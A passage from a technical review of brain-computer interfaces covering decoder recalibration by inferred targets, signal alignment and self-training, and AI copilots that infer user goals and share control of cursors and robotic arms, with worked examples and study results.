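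1. **List the possible targets.** The software divides the screen into a 20 × 20 grid and treats each of the 400 squares as a possible target. The prior, meaning how likely each target is before any evidence, is the same for all of them.

2. **Assume that targets rarely change.** At each 20-millisecond step, the model gives a probability of 0.999 that the user is still aiming at the same square, and divides the remaining 0.001 equally among the other 399. This implies a change of target every 20 seconds on average. Real trials took only a second or so, so the model needs consistent evidence before it switches.

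3. **Score each target against the cursor's movement.** If the user is aiming at a target, the cursor should be moving roughly towards it. For a velocity that points $\theta$ away from the direction to a target at distance $d$, the model uses a bell-shaped distribution for angles:

$$P(\theta) \propto e^{\kappa(d)\cos\theta}, \qquad \kappa(d) = \frac{\kappa_0}{1 + e^{-\beta(d - d_0)}}$$

The larger $\kappa$ is, the more weight the angle gets. $\kappa$ shrinks close to the target, where a small change in position can change the angle a lot. If $\kappa$ is 2 and there are two distant candidates, one straight ahead and one 60 degrees to the side, a single step makes the first $e^{2(1-0.5)} \approx 2.7$ times as likely as the second. Five such steps, which take a tenth of a second, make it about 148 times as likely.

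4. **Find the best sequence.** An algorithm called a Viterbi search picks the most likely series of targets for the whole recording. The label for any moment therefore depends on what the cursor did afterwards as well as before. A second calculation gives the probability of each target at each moment, and the square of the highest one becomes the weight $w_t$. A moment with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81, nine times as much as one with a probability of 0.3.

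5. **Refit the decoder.** The pseudo-label $\hat y_t$ is the inferred target's position minus the cursor's position. The software then finds the weights $D$ that minimise

$$\sum_t w_t\,\lVert \hat y_t - D x_t \rVert^2$$

where $x_t$ is the list of firing rates. The last step is much like ReFIT, with inferred targets in place of cued ones.

The weights are probably too confident because the model treats each step as new evidence. The decoder smooths the velocity, so neighbouring steps contain largely the same information. This might help explain why the weighting improved results for T5 but worsened them for T11, whose signals were noisier. Wilson and colleagues recommend testing the weighting for each user.

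### Aligning the signals instead

The main alternative, distribution alignment, transforms the new day's neural activity until its overall distribution resembles the old day's, then passes it to the old decoder, without any need to guess what the user wanted. One version, factor analysis stabilization, summarises the activity on all the electrodes as a few shared patterns. It picks out electrodes whose signals seem unchanged and uses them to work out how to rotate the new patterns onto the old ones. Another version, ADAN, trains a neural network to do the matching.

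Alignment can go wrong when the activity looks much the same from every angle. If a user moves equally often in all directions, the activity may form something like a ring. A ring rotated by 45 degrees still matches the original, but every command is then 45 degrees off. The unchanged electrodes are supposed to prevent this error, but their number falls over time.

Wilson and colleagues compared the methods on 239 pairs of T5's sessions in which correcting the baseline alone still gave tolerable results. That correction reached a median of 78% of the score of a decoder recalibrated with the true targets, while PRI-T and the two alignment methods all reached 89–91%. All three failed when the weights had turned by more than about 90 degrees.

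They reasoned that daily recalibration would break a large change into small ones, and tested this by simulating two months of cursor use. They matched the simulation's noise and average rate of drift to T5's recordings, and limited each trial to ten seconds.

| Method | Average seconds to reach a target on day 60 |
| --- | --- |
| Original decoder, with only its speed adjusted | 9.57 |
| Alignment directly to day 0 | 8.58 |
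| PRI-T applied once, using the day-0 decoder | 7.91 |
| Click-based labels, every day | 1.78 |
| Recalibration with the true targets, every day | 1.54 |
| PRI-T, every day | 1.50 |

Daily alignment did better than a single alignment to day 0, but trials still took about twice as long as with the true targets, and in some sessions the cursor was uncontrollable. The daily rotations have to be combined, and each contains a small error that the method cannot detect or remove. Random errors of about 5 degrees a day, for example, would add up to about 39 degrees after 60 days. The simulation may make daily updating look somewhat easier than it is, because Wilson and colleagues deliberately kept the amount of drift similar from one day to the next, as they expect it to be in future implants with many more electrodes.

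They then compared three decoders in sessions spread over 28 days, as T5 moved a cursor to randomly placed targets. The software alternated between PRI-T, factor analysis stabilization and the original decoder with a running baseline correction. PRI-T consistently performed best, and its advantage was largest when T5's tuning had drifted furthest from its starting point. Stabilization was erratic and often no better than the original decoder. In a separate test in the second week, in which T5 did not control the cursor, the correlation between decoder output and the true direction was 0.14 (81%) higher for PRI-T than for stabilization. By day 28, T5's neural activity had apparently moved back towards its original state. The original decoder's average time per target fell from 6.83 seconds on day 14 to 3.61 seconds on day 28, and stabilization's performance also recovered.

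This is good evidence that target inference can work in a person for a month, but weaker evidence about which of the two approaches is better. The version of alignment that T5 used always referred back to day 0, and Wilson and colleagues did not try the daily version with him. They also note that switching decoders every few minutes may have put alignment at a disadvantage. The procedure still needed a little calibration, since T5 had to relax for 30 seconds at the start of each day so that the software could reset the baseline.

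Other results on alignment are mixed. Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, recorded two people imagining reaches over 1,106 and 871 days. After alignment, the underlying patterns were stable, though these recordings came from a different part of the brain. Fan, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, tested factor analysis stabilization on attempted handwriting, which involves more complex activity than steering a cursor. It barely changed the share of wrong words, which was 23.0% with stabilization and 23.2% without.

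### When a system learns from its own mistakes

In simulation, PRI-T corrected a badly misaligned decoder even though it infers the targets from that decoder's own output, which might have made the errors steadily worse. Wilson and colleagues let the decoder drift until it was at least 70 degrees out of line with the neural activity, then switched on PRI-T. With enough data, most of the error was gone within five simulated days.

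The method can correct drift because the user reacts to the cursor's errors. Suppose the decoder has drifted so that the cursor veers 40 degrees to the left of wherever the user aims. At first the inferred target is also too far left. But the user sees the error and steers back, so the path ends at the real target. Because the model uses the whole path to infer the target, it can label even the early part as aimed there. The labels now point about 40 degrees to the right of the decoder's original output, and refitting corrects the error. On recorded data the user can't react, so the inferred targets stay 40 degrees too far left and the refitted decoder keeps the error. Wilson and colleagues think this is why PRI-T failed on recorded sessions that were far apart but recovered from large errors in simulation, where the user model could respond to the cursor's position and correct its course.

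This recalibration depends on the user being able to reach the target eventually. The click-based method got much worse when the simulated signals were weak, because there were few successful selections to learn from. PRI-T lasted longer because it can infer a direction even when the cursor never reaches the target. Recalibration also depends on the user having a target. Wilson and colleagues tried both methods on recordings of T11 writing emails, browsing the web and reading e-books. PRI-T generally needed less data than the click-based method, and with more data it came close to matching a decoder trained on known targets. But both methods needed an extra rule that gave little weight to moments when the cursor was barely moving, when T11 was presumably not trying to steer. The team also chose three sessions in which his control was reasonably good, and tested the new decoders only on recordings.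 The work has not yet shown that either method can keep a cursor usable through weeks of ordinary life.

When a person is writing text, the statistics of language can help recalibrate the decoder. In Fan and colleagues' system, CORP, participant T5 attempted to write sentences by hand, and a language model turned the decoder's uncertain letters into the most plausible words. The software then used the corrected sentence as the pseudo-label and retrained the decoder in about nine seconds. Over 403 days of roughly monthly use, an average of 6% of the words were wrong, compared with 27% when the decoder stayed fixed. About ten sentences were enough to recover most of the accuracy lost since the previous session.

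Fan and colleagues then measured how much the mistakes in the labels reduced accuracy. On recorded data, the decoder got 3.7% of words wrong after retraining on the pseudo-labels and 2.1% after retraining on the true sentences. When they removed the language model, so that the decoder learned from its own raw letters, the share of wrong letters rose from 4.8% to 19.2%. They also replaced, inserted and deleted letters at random in the true sentences, and found that the retrained decoder's errors grew slightly more slowly than the errors in the labels. Random mistakes partly cancel out because a letter that is mislabelled in one sentence has the right label in many others.

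Drift produces systematic mistakes. If the signals for "cold" have come to resemble those for "old", the decoder will tend to output "old" each time the person tries to say "cold". A language model is unlikely to correct "I'm old", because it is a plausible sentence. The software then trains the decoder to produce "old" from the signals for "cold", which makes the same mistake more likely.

In *ALIGN*, Zhang, Sabatini and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of errors that seem to compound. They used recordings of the man with ALS attempting to speak, trained a decoder on only five sessions, and let it start adapting to its own language-corrected output 71 days later. In that first session, 51% of the words were wrong. The error rate was 87% on day 84 and 99% on day 86. For a decoder trained on another participant with ALS, it rose from 56% to more than 90% between the first and second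 test sessions. The figures for the man don't include the same decoder without self-training, so they don't show exactly how much of the decline was due to bad labels and how much to further drift. But a rise of 12 points in two days is what one would expect if the decoder was learning from its own errors and making more of them.

These results are compatible with CORP's success. CORP started from a decoder trained on 21 sessions, most of its labels were right, and each round of retraining mixed in older sentences whose true text was known. Leaving out the older sentences raised the share of wrong letters from 4.8% to 6.4%. Zhang and colleagues began with about half the words wrong, so the language model presumably produced many fluent but wrong sentences. The evidence so far suggests that self-training works when the decoder is still mostly right and the steps are small, but can fail badly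 after a long gap. This is a problem for users, who would most want to skip calibration after a long illness or a holiday.

Designers can also limit how much a bad label changes the network. In *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding*, Feghhi, Kaasyap and colleagues (2025) make only one small adjustment after each sentence, and only to the network's first layer. They reason that drift mostly alters the incoming signals, and that a network can deteriorate quickly when all of it adapts. In Fan and colleagues' handwriting test, however, updating only the input layer left 7.0% of letters wrong, compared with 4.8% when the whole network could change.

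Discarding low-confidence labels will miss errors that a decoder makes with high confidence. *CFSPMNet* (2026), which describes an EEG decoder for people who have had a stroke, warns that a stroke can change brain activity in ways that a decoder trained on other patients will misinterpret. Its method accepts a pseudo-label only if the prediction is confident and the activity also fits the pattern that patients share for that movement. In rehabilitation, patients learn from the device's response which attempts were right, so a wrong label can mistrain the patient as well as the decoder.

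The most reliable safeguard is to ask users what they meant. The speech system that Card and colleagues describe retrains in the background during home use, but its longer training runs between sessions use only sentences that its user copied from a screen or confirmed as correct. His confirmation supplies information about what he meant, which neither the decoder nor the language model has.

Asking all the time would be tiresome, so it would help to detect when the decoder has gone wrong. Pun and colleagues propose a warning score, MINDFUL, which doesn't require knowing what the user intends. It compares the last minute of neural activity and decoder output with a reference period of good control, and rises as the two become less alike. Across the recordings, the score's correlation with actual direction errors was 0.93 for T11 and 0.72 for T5. The reference period didn't have to come from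 the same task, and one from web browsing also worked. But they calculated the score only after the recordings were made, and only for decoders that stayed fixed. If a decoder that retrains itself learned a wrong mapping while the neural activity stayed the same, comparing neural activity alone would miss the error.

### Decoders that need less recalibration

Training a decoder on many days of data exposes it to some of the signal variation that will occur later. T11's decoder, a recurrent neural network trained on selected past data, lasted about three months. T5's linear decoder, trained on a single day, was performing poorly within two weeks. T11 and T5 are different people, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the decoders. In Fan and colleagues' handwriting study, more training days made recalibration more accurate, but the benefit levelled off after about ten days.

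ALIGN, a method from Zhang and colleagues, trains a speech decoder to ignore differences between days. It uses two networks. The first identifies speech sounds, and the second uses the first one's internal activity to identify which session a recording came from. Training rewards the first network for getting the sounds right and penalises it when the second identifies the session, so the first learns to discard whatever distinguishes one day from another. The training also stretches and compresses the recordings in time, because people don't attempt a sentence at the same speed every day. The method needs some recordings from later days, but nobody has to label them.

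For the participant whose decoder had collapsed to more than 90% wrong words, the ALIGN version stayed between 29% and 33% wrong while adapting to its own output, evidently because a better starting point kept the pseudo-labels accurate enough to learn from. For the man with ALS, ALIGN only slowed the decline. His share of wrong words rose from 45% to 72% over the same 15 days, far too high for conversation. ALIGN could not make up for having only five training sessions and a gap of more than two months.

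In his daily life, the same man needs much less calibration because his decoders are trained on all his earlier data. For speech, he starts the day with 0 to 20 prompted sentences, as he prefers. For the cursor, Card and colleagues replaced a linear decoder with a recurrent network, and the time he needed to gain control each day fell from 2.0 minutes to 0.8. His total calibration time fell from about 17 minutes a day to 9. They had also changed the calibration task a month earlier, so the new decoder may not account for all of the reduction.

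Recordings from other people could spare a new user even the first long calibration. This is harder, since no two people have electrodes next to the same neurons. *UniBCI* (2026) notes that alignment methods still lose accuracy on new people and tasks. One workaround is to train most of the network on recordings from many people and fit a small part to each user. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes one such network, BIT, trained on 367 hours of intracortical recordings from humans and monkeys during both speech and arm movements.

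The same review describes an ECoG speech decoder that worked on people it had not been trained on. When each of 43 participants was left out of the training in turn, the decoder's output had an average correlation of 0.77 with the real speech. In a group of 15 whose data it had been trained on, the average correlation was 0.84, about the same as for decoders built for each person separately. But turning the output into a voice required a synthesizer trained on recordings of that person speaking, and someone who lost their speech years ago may not have such recordings.

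*EDAPT* (Haxel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) starts with an EEG decoder trained on many users and keeps adjusting it to the new user during use. Most of the improvement came from combining this initial training with the ongoing adjustment, while aligning the signals helped further on only some datasets. The paper presents the method as a way to eliminate calibration, and it does remove the separate session at the start. However, the adjustments are supervised, so the system still has to find out what the user was trying to do.

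## AI copilots that infer the goal and share control

A copilot has to guess the user's goal during the movement and act on that guess, whereas recalibration software can work out the goal afterward because it only uses it to retrain the decoder. The copilot's help can make a weak signal much more useful, but a wrong guess also affects how the arm moves.

### Weighing brain signals against context

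A copilot starts with a goal set, the list of goals that it treats as possible, and a prior for each one. It then combines the priors with the neural evidence $e$ by Bayes' rule:

$$P(g \mid e) \propto P(g)\,P(e \mid g)$$

The prior $P(g)$ for goal $g$ comes from context, such as the time of day or what a camera detects on the table. The likelihood $P(e \mid g)$ is how probable the neural evidence $e$ would be if $g$ were the goal. The copilot multiplies the two for every goal and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

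Suppose a woman with a robotic arm has two cups in front of her. The decoded movement is twice as likely if she wants cup A as if she wants cup B. But at this hour, she has chosen cup B five times as often as cup A. Multiplying past choices by the neural evidence gives cup A a score of 1 × 2 = 2 and cup B a score of 5 × 1 = 5, so B has a probability of 5/7, or about 71%. The copilot picks B, even though the decoded movement favors A.

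If the copilot's prior about what the user wants is accurate, relying on it improves the overall success rate. Suppose a user chooses between cup A and cup B and wants B five times out of six, and a single reading of her brain activity points to the right cup two times out of three. A device that follows the reading alone fetches the right cup 67% of the time. The copilot is right 83% of the time because it always fetches B, since one reading is never enough to outweigh the prior. But when she wants A, her success rate falls from 67% to zero, which the overall average doesn't show.

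She can still get cup A by persisting. Three independent readings that each favour A by 2 to 1 together favour it by 8 to 1, which outweighs the prior. Like PRI-T, though, a copilot will be too confident if it treats closely spaced readings as independent.

The likelihood requires a model of how people steer. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, assume that people mostly push towards their goal but make mistakes:

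$$P(h \mid x, g) \propto e^{-\beta\,\mathrm{cost}(h)}$$

Here $h$ is the user's input at position $x$. The cost grows as the input's direction deviates more from the goal or its speed deviates more from the ideal, and $\beta$ represents how consistently the user steers. The team fitted the model to 1,968 cursor paths. On 194 new paths, it identified the right goal 75% of the time after a quarter of the path, 91% after half and 99% after three quarters. Their system, BRACE, was built for cleaner input than EEG, and the people who tested it used a game controller. For a noisy brain signal, $\beta$ would presumably have to be much lower, and the copilot would need more of the path to reach the same accuracy.

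### Blending two commands

The copilot's guess then has to affect the movement. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the usual formula, a weighted average of the two commands:

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{user}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{copilot}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the user has full control, and at $\alpha = 1$ the copilot does. Suppose the decoder's output is 4 cm/s to the right, towards cup A, and the copilot's command is 4 cm/s forwards, towards cup B. If $\alpha$ is 0.25, the arm moves 3 cm/s right and 1 cm/s forwards, about 18 degrees off the user's course. If $\alpha$ is 0.75, the arm moves about 72 degrees off that course.

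When both commands have the same top speed, an $\alpha$ above 0.5 also prevents the user from turning the arm back. At 0.75, if she pushes directly away from cup B at 4 cm/s, the arm still approaches it at 2 cm/s.

Some systems keep $\alpha$ fixed, while others raise it as the copilot becomes more confident. The BRACE paper proves that, under certain assumptions about when help is useful, the best $\alpha$ falls as the goal becomes less certain and rises as obstacles leave less room for error. In its experiment, 12 people steered a cursor around obstacles. BRACE's average $\alpha$ was 0.28 at the start of a movement and 0.74 once the goal had become clearer. Participants succeeded in 72.1% of trials without help, 86.8% when they set $\alpha$ themselves, and 98.3% with BRACE. Their average time fell from 8.4 seconds without help to 3.3 with BRACE. A few people preferred to steer unaided. The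 screen highlighted the inferred goal and displayed the current amount of help, so participants could notice a wrong guess early.

Tying the amount of help to the copilot's confidence protects the user only when that confidence is low. If the woman's habit favoured cup B by 20 to 1, the same neural evidence for A would still leave B with a 91% probability. The copilot would then push her strongly toward B, even on the rare occasions when she wanted A.

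### Intervening only when every goal benefits

A copilot can also help without choosing a goal. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, let the user's command through unchanged unless the copilot's command would be better for every goal in the set. To compare commands, they first train an expert program that knows the goal. It provides a value $Q(s, a \mid g)$, the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ if the goal is $g$. For a finite list of goals $G$, the copilot's advantage is

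$$A = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \operatorname{sign}\big(Q(s, a_{\text{copilot}} \mid g) - Q(s, a_{\text{user}} \mid g)\big)$$

Each goal counts as +1 if the copilot's action is better for reaching it and −1 if the user's action is better. The copilot intervenes only when $A = 1$, which requires its action to be better for every goal.

In the two-cup example, this copilot cannot divert the arm from cup A to cup B, because the user's command is better for reaching A. If the arm is about to hit the edge of the table, a detour is better for reaching either cup, so the copilot takes over. The rule doesn't use prior probabilities for the goals, so it protects a rarely chosen goal as much as a daily one.

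McMahan and colleagues tested the rule on eight people who used two joysticks to land a simulated spacecraft at a marked site. The copilot had no information about which site was marked, and the participants didn't know which kind of help they were getting.

| Outcome | No copilot | Copilot always active | Copilot intervenes selectively |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landed at the marked site | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
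| Crashed | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |
| Landed elsewhere | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |

The always-active copilot prevented more crashes, but it often kept people from landing at all or landed them in the wrong place. Participants rated their influence on the craft about as high with selective help as when flying alone, and significantly higher than with constant help.

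McMahan and colleagues also prove that selective intervention does no worse than a near-perfect user alone, and no worse than the copilot alone when the user performs very poorly. This guarantee assumes that the values are accurate and that the user's real goal is in the set.

With selective intervention, the copilot can't help much when goals compete. If two cups stand on opposite sides of the table, almost any movement is good for reaching one of them, so a user with a weak signal gets little help reaching either. In a simulated task with three similar-looking bins, Farhadi and colleagues found that selective intervention succeeded 68% of the time and BRACE 86%. They developed BRACE themselves, but the result is what one would expect from the rule. This weakness would matter more with EEG than with joysticks, since a bad EEG decoder will often send an arm to the wrong object without endangering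 anything.

### The UCLA copilots

The UCLA laboratory behind the spacecraft experiment has also tested copilots with live EEG, publishing the results in September 2025. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes the four participants as three people without motor impairments and a man paralysed from the waist down. He attempted the movements that the decoder detected without making them, while the others made theirs. All four used decoders trained to ignore eye movements.

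In the cursor task, participants had to reach one of eight targets arranged in a circle and stay on it for half a second. The targets were 2.3 cm across. The copilot received the cursor's position and the decoded velocity, but neither the EEG nor the identity of the target. From the path so far, a recurrent network gave each of nine possible targets (the eight plus the centre) a number between 0 and 1. Lee and colleagues call these numbers goal probabilities, though they don't have to add up to 1. Each target then attracted the cursor as if it carried an electric charge, and a target with a higher number pulled harder. The copilot's velocity was the sum of the pulls, and the software added it to the decoder's:

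$$v = 0.6\,v_{\text{decoder}} + 0.3\,v_{\text{copilot}}$$

The network learned from practice how cursor paths relate to targets, without explicitly multiplying a prior by a likelihood. Its main advantage over the decoder was the information that the user wanted one of nine exact spots.

The copilot trained with a simulated user because training with real people would have taken far too long. The simulated user always tried to head for the correct target at a fixed speed. To imitate EEG control, the team made each change of direction take 300 to 600 milliseconds, added directional errors with a standard deviation of 60 degrees during the change, and made the velocity jitter throughout. The copilot earned reward whenever the cursor got closer to the target and lost reward whenever it moved away. After 1.2 million training steps, the copilot also worked with real users. But the simulated user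 had only one goal per trial, and the software cleared the network's memory before each new trial. Someone using a computer at home doesn't work in trials, so the copilot would have to detect when one goal had ended and another had begun.

With the copilot, the paralysed man hit 3.9 times as many targets per minute and the other participants 2.1 times as many, according to the published figures in Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*. In the preprint, the time needed to first touch the target did not change significantly, but the median time between first touching it and finally holding it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05. This suggests that the copilot helped mostly by steadying a cursor that had already reached the target, when the goal was fairly easy to guess.

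Lee and colleagues say the copilot must have inferred the right goal on every successful trial, or the cursor would never have reached it. This doesn't quite follow, because the decoder was also moving the cursor and could sometimes have overcome a weak pull from the copilot in the wrong direction.

### What the robotic arm did by itself

The arm's copilot was simpler. An image-recognition model used a camera to locate coloured blocks and coloured crosses on a table. The user steered the gripper over the table in two dimensions. When the gripper came within 2.54 cm of the centre of a block, the arm picked the block up automatically. It put the block down when the gripper came within 2.54 cm of a free cross or of the place where the block had been.

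Under this rule, the copilot treats being near an object as proof that the user wants it. If the user steers over a red block on the way to a blue one, the arm picks up the red one. The team placed blocks at random but moved any that landed within about 5 cm of another, because at that distance the two pick-up zones nearly touch and leave no safe path between the blocks.

The team measured the benefit with single-block trials. Participants had to put one named block on one named cross, with 40 seconds of steering time for each half of the job, and any wrong pick or placement counted as a failure. Without the copilot, they triggered a pick or placement by keeping the gripper within a 6 cm radius for four seconds. The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* gives the number of successful trials:

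| Participant | Without the copilot | With the copilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S2 (paralysed) | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| H1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| H2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| H4 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The copilot helped every participant. They knew when it was on, but this is unlikely to explain such large improvements. Even with the copilot, the paralysed man failed more than two thirds of his trials.

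A much higher figure, 93%, comes from another task, in which participants had to move four blocks to four crosses in a given order and could correct mistakes by returning a wrong block or moving a misplaced one. At the end of the paralysed man's seven trials, 93% of his blocks were on the right cross, which works out at 26 of 28. Wang and colleagues call this a 93% success rate, but it measures how many blocks ended up in place, not how often the copilot carried out his intentions correctly the first time. The two results are compatible because a person who can undo errors may get nearly everything right in the end even if individual attempts often fail.

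The corrections took time. He needed a median of about six and a half minutes for a sequence that requires at least eight picks and placements. The corrections also depended on mistakes being easy to fix, since a block on the wrong cross does no harm and stays where it is. If a copilot poured hot tea into the wrong cup, reversing the movement wouldn't undo the mistake.

UCLA Samueli reports that he could not complete the arm task without AI. The supplement lists trials without the copilot only for the single-block task, so the evidence for this comparison comes from that task.

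In four of his seven sequence trials, the arm also used the decoded direction of movement to choose between objects and acted only on the one that scored highest. Twice this made it pass over a cross without placing the block, and once it skipped the correct block and picked up a wrong one. The team kept these errors in the results. This small example illustrates how goal inference can prevent some accidental pick-ups but introduce new mistakes.

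In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), Eduardo Fernández of Miguel Hernández University, an outside expert, called the work a preliminary proof of concept, noting that it involved a single patient and that the tasks did not simulate daily life. He said that the AI helps without taking control away from the user. This is mostly true of the gripper's movement, which the user steered, but the user had no separate command for closing the gripper.

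### Reading the goal once

In a more ambitious design, the decoder doesn't control any of the movement. *NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) infers the goal from a short stretch of brain activity and leaves the grasp to a learned robot policy, a neural network that turns camera images and the arm's joint positions into movements.

The team used existing recordings from monkeys making reaching movements. For the main experiment, an encoder converted one second of activity from a monkey's motor areas into 128 numbers, which the team call the intent. They had trained the encoder to identify which of seven directions the monkey was reaching in, and it was right on 90.6% of new trials. The robot was a simulated arm facing three coloured cubes. Its policy had learned from 207 demonstrations. Each arrangement of cubes appeared in three of them, each time with a different cube as the target, so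 the images alone did not show which one to pick up. During a test, the system read the intent once and held it fixed. About every half second, the policy received new images and planned the arm's next movements.

The team tested whether the brain activity determined which cube the arm chose. With the original recordings, the arm approached the intended cube in all 30 scenes and lifted it in 27. The team then replaced each recording with one from a different direction and left everything else the same. In 14 scenes the new direction pointed at an empty spot, so those scenes couldn't show whether the arm would switch cubes. In the other 16 it pointed at another cube. The arm followed the new direction in 13 of these and lifted nothing in three. It never lifted the original cube. This is good evidence that the neural input controlled which object the arm went for.

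Across 132 scenes, the arm completed 107 grasps (81%) when the policy received all 128 numbers, compared with 91 (69%) when it received only the name of the decoded direction. Replacing each trial's numbers with the average for its direction worked just as well, so the improvement didn't depend on extra information about what the monkey wanted on a particular trial. The policy apparently learned more easily from the 128 numbers than from a name.

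In some of the recorded mazes, barriers or distractors made the monkey set off in a different direction from its final target. The team compared the primary motor cortex, which is closely tied to the movement under way, with the premotor cortex, which is more involved in planning. Intent inferred from the premotor cortex led to 102 completed grasps out of 132, compared with 70 for the primary motor cortex. On straight reaches, where the movement and the goal were in the same direction, the goal could be inferred about equally well from either area. A copilot that treats the first attempted movement as the goal could therefore do well in simple tests but worse when the user has to go around an obstacle.

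A wrong goal in this design is more serious than a wrong velocity in continuous control. A continuous decoder produces a new velocity many times a second, so the user can correct an error with the next few commands. NI-ACT keeps the same goal for the whole attempt and takes no further commands. If the encoder picks the red cube instead of the blue one, each new camera image only helps the arm reach the red cube more accurately, and the movement looks competent even though the goal is wrong. If the encoder is wrong on one trial in ten, the arm will go after the wrong object about one time in ten, no matter how good the robot is.

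Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say such a system must offer a way to revise the intent, but they did not build or test one. No person or animal controlled the robot. The monkeys had made their reaches years earlier, and the team matched recordings to scenes only by direction. They call the control closed-loop because the policy responded to its own camera images, not because a user watched the arm and reacted. Their results can't show whether a user would notice a wrong choice in time, how tiring the system would be or whether the encoder would survive drift between sessions.

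### Goals missing from the set

Bayes' rule can't recover a goal that isn't in the goal set, because that goal's prior is zero and multiplying it by any likelihood still gives zero. The copilot may also give a wrong goal a high probability, because the probabilities of the goals in the set have to add up to 1. Suppose the woman is reaching for a napkin and the goal set contains only the two cups. Her movement fits both cups badly, with a likelihood of 0.03 for A and 0.01 for B. With equal priors, rescaling gives A a probability of 75%. This discards the most useful information, that neither cup explains her movement.

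*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) describes a robot that estimates how well its known goals explain the user's input. The robot helps less when none of them fits, and it can learn the new goal for later. The method worked in a simulator with a joystick. However, an operator who wants a known goal but gives very noisy input can look like someone pursuing a new one. This is a problem for a BCI because the people with the noisiest signals need the most help and would be the most likely to lose it.

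Another response is to let the user act on things the copilot doesn't know about. *Multiagent Copilot Approach for Shared Autonomy* (Phang and Hirata, 2023) used EEG recordings of 12 people imagining hand and foot movements. These recordings steered a player around a simulated board, where some targets were invisible to the AI but supposedly visible to the person. Two classifiers decoded each stretch of EEG. If they agreed, their command went ahead, and if they disagreed, the AI's choice could break the tie. This combination reached more of the hidden targets than the AI alone and failed less often than the EEG alone. But if another network, the blocker, judged a command likely to take the player off the board, it could substitute the AI's move. This could redirect a player from a hidden target near the edge towards a target the AI knew about.

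McMahan and colleagues also tested their rule without a list of goals, by treating the arm's possible next positions as stand-in goals. For a simulated user with noisy control, this raised the hit rate from 1.6 to 2.9 targets a minute, compared with 3.3 when the copilot was given the real range of goals. The method therefore kept most of the benefit, at least in a task where every goal was a position. Wanting to push a cup away, or to leave it alone, is harder to represent as a position.

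For tasks with no definite goals, such as drawing, Lee and colleagues say that their system would work as an ordinary BCI without a copilot. That is a sensible fallback, but it depends on detecting that the user has started drawing. If the copilot keeps its old list of targets, it will pull the line towards the nearest button.

### Changes of mind

A user may also switch from one goal in the set to another. A simple Bayesian copilot accumulates evidence, so it responds more slowly to the switch the longer the user has pursued the first goal. After 30 readings that each favour cup A by 2 to 1, it takes 30 readings that favour cup B by the same ratio to make the two equally likely.

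The remedy is to assume that goals sometimes change, as Wilson and colleagues did when they inferred targets for recalibration. With two goals and an assumed 0.001 chance of a switch at each step, about nine readings that favour cup B are enough to make it the more likely goal, however long the user was heading for cup A. Assuming a higher chance of switching makes the copilot respond faster, but also more likely to mistake a few noisy readings for a change of mind.

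Updating the probabilities isn't always enough, because the robot's help can leave the user unable to express a new goal. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020) describes a robot arm that changes what a simple controller does as the robot grows more confident about the goal. While the robot is unsure which coffee cup the user wants, the user's inputs choose between cups. Once it is confident, the same inputs adjust how the arm approaches the chosen cup. In tests, simulated users first moved towards the wrong cup and then tried to switch. The longer they waited, the harder it was to switch, until no input would move the arm to the other cup. Training the controller so that the user's inputs could still change the goal solved the problem in simulation. Those simulated users steered almost perfectly after changing their minds, so a real person with a noisy decoder would probably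 find switching harder.

### What users give up

People don't always want the most effective assistance. According to *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface*, systems that take over a whole action after detecting a brain signal can outperform direct control, yet users in earlier research preferred more control. Farhadi and colleagues warn in a 2025 review that systems which often override people without a clear reason cause frustration and erode trust. Lee and colleagues say that shared control may reduce users' autonomy, and propose selective intervention as a possible solution.

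One argument for sharing control is that steering every movement is exhausting. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, a 2026 editorial, cites work in which users could either control a robot directly or give it a high-level goal. More automation significantly reduced their workload without making the tasks less accurate or efficient. Another argument is that a person has little control to lose over an action they can't perform at all. The paralysed man in the UCLA study completed none of his single-block trials without the copilot, so the automatic grasp gave him choices he didn't have before.

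These replies are persuasive when the copilot gets the goal right. Most people would gladly give up control over the angle of the gripper if they got the cup they wanted. Losing the choice of cup is worse, and as the example of the two cups shows, it happens mainly when the user makes an unusual choice. Ratings don't establish how large this loss is, because a user can feel in control of a movement that the copilot has partly redirected.

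Some designs let the user choose the goal and automate the rest. In *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues, 2026), people picked an object by looking at it, then chose an action from a menu, such as "Place" or "Use", by imagining a movement. Eighteen healthy participants used the system to take a drink, open a drawer and operate an oven, and rated its usability "good" on average. The copilot doesn't have to guess which object the user wants, but the user can only choose actions on the menu, and people with some kinds of paralysis can't control their gaze reliably.

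A copilot that has inferred the right goal still has to decide when to act. A person may look at a cup and want it, but only after a visitor has finished speaking. *NeuroCommitSSM* (2026) therefore separates whether the robot can carry out an action from whether the user is ready to commit to it. A copilot that is unsure of either can ask first, which takes time but lets the user refuse.

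## Language models in speech and typing interfaces

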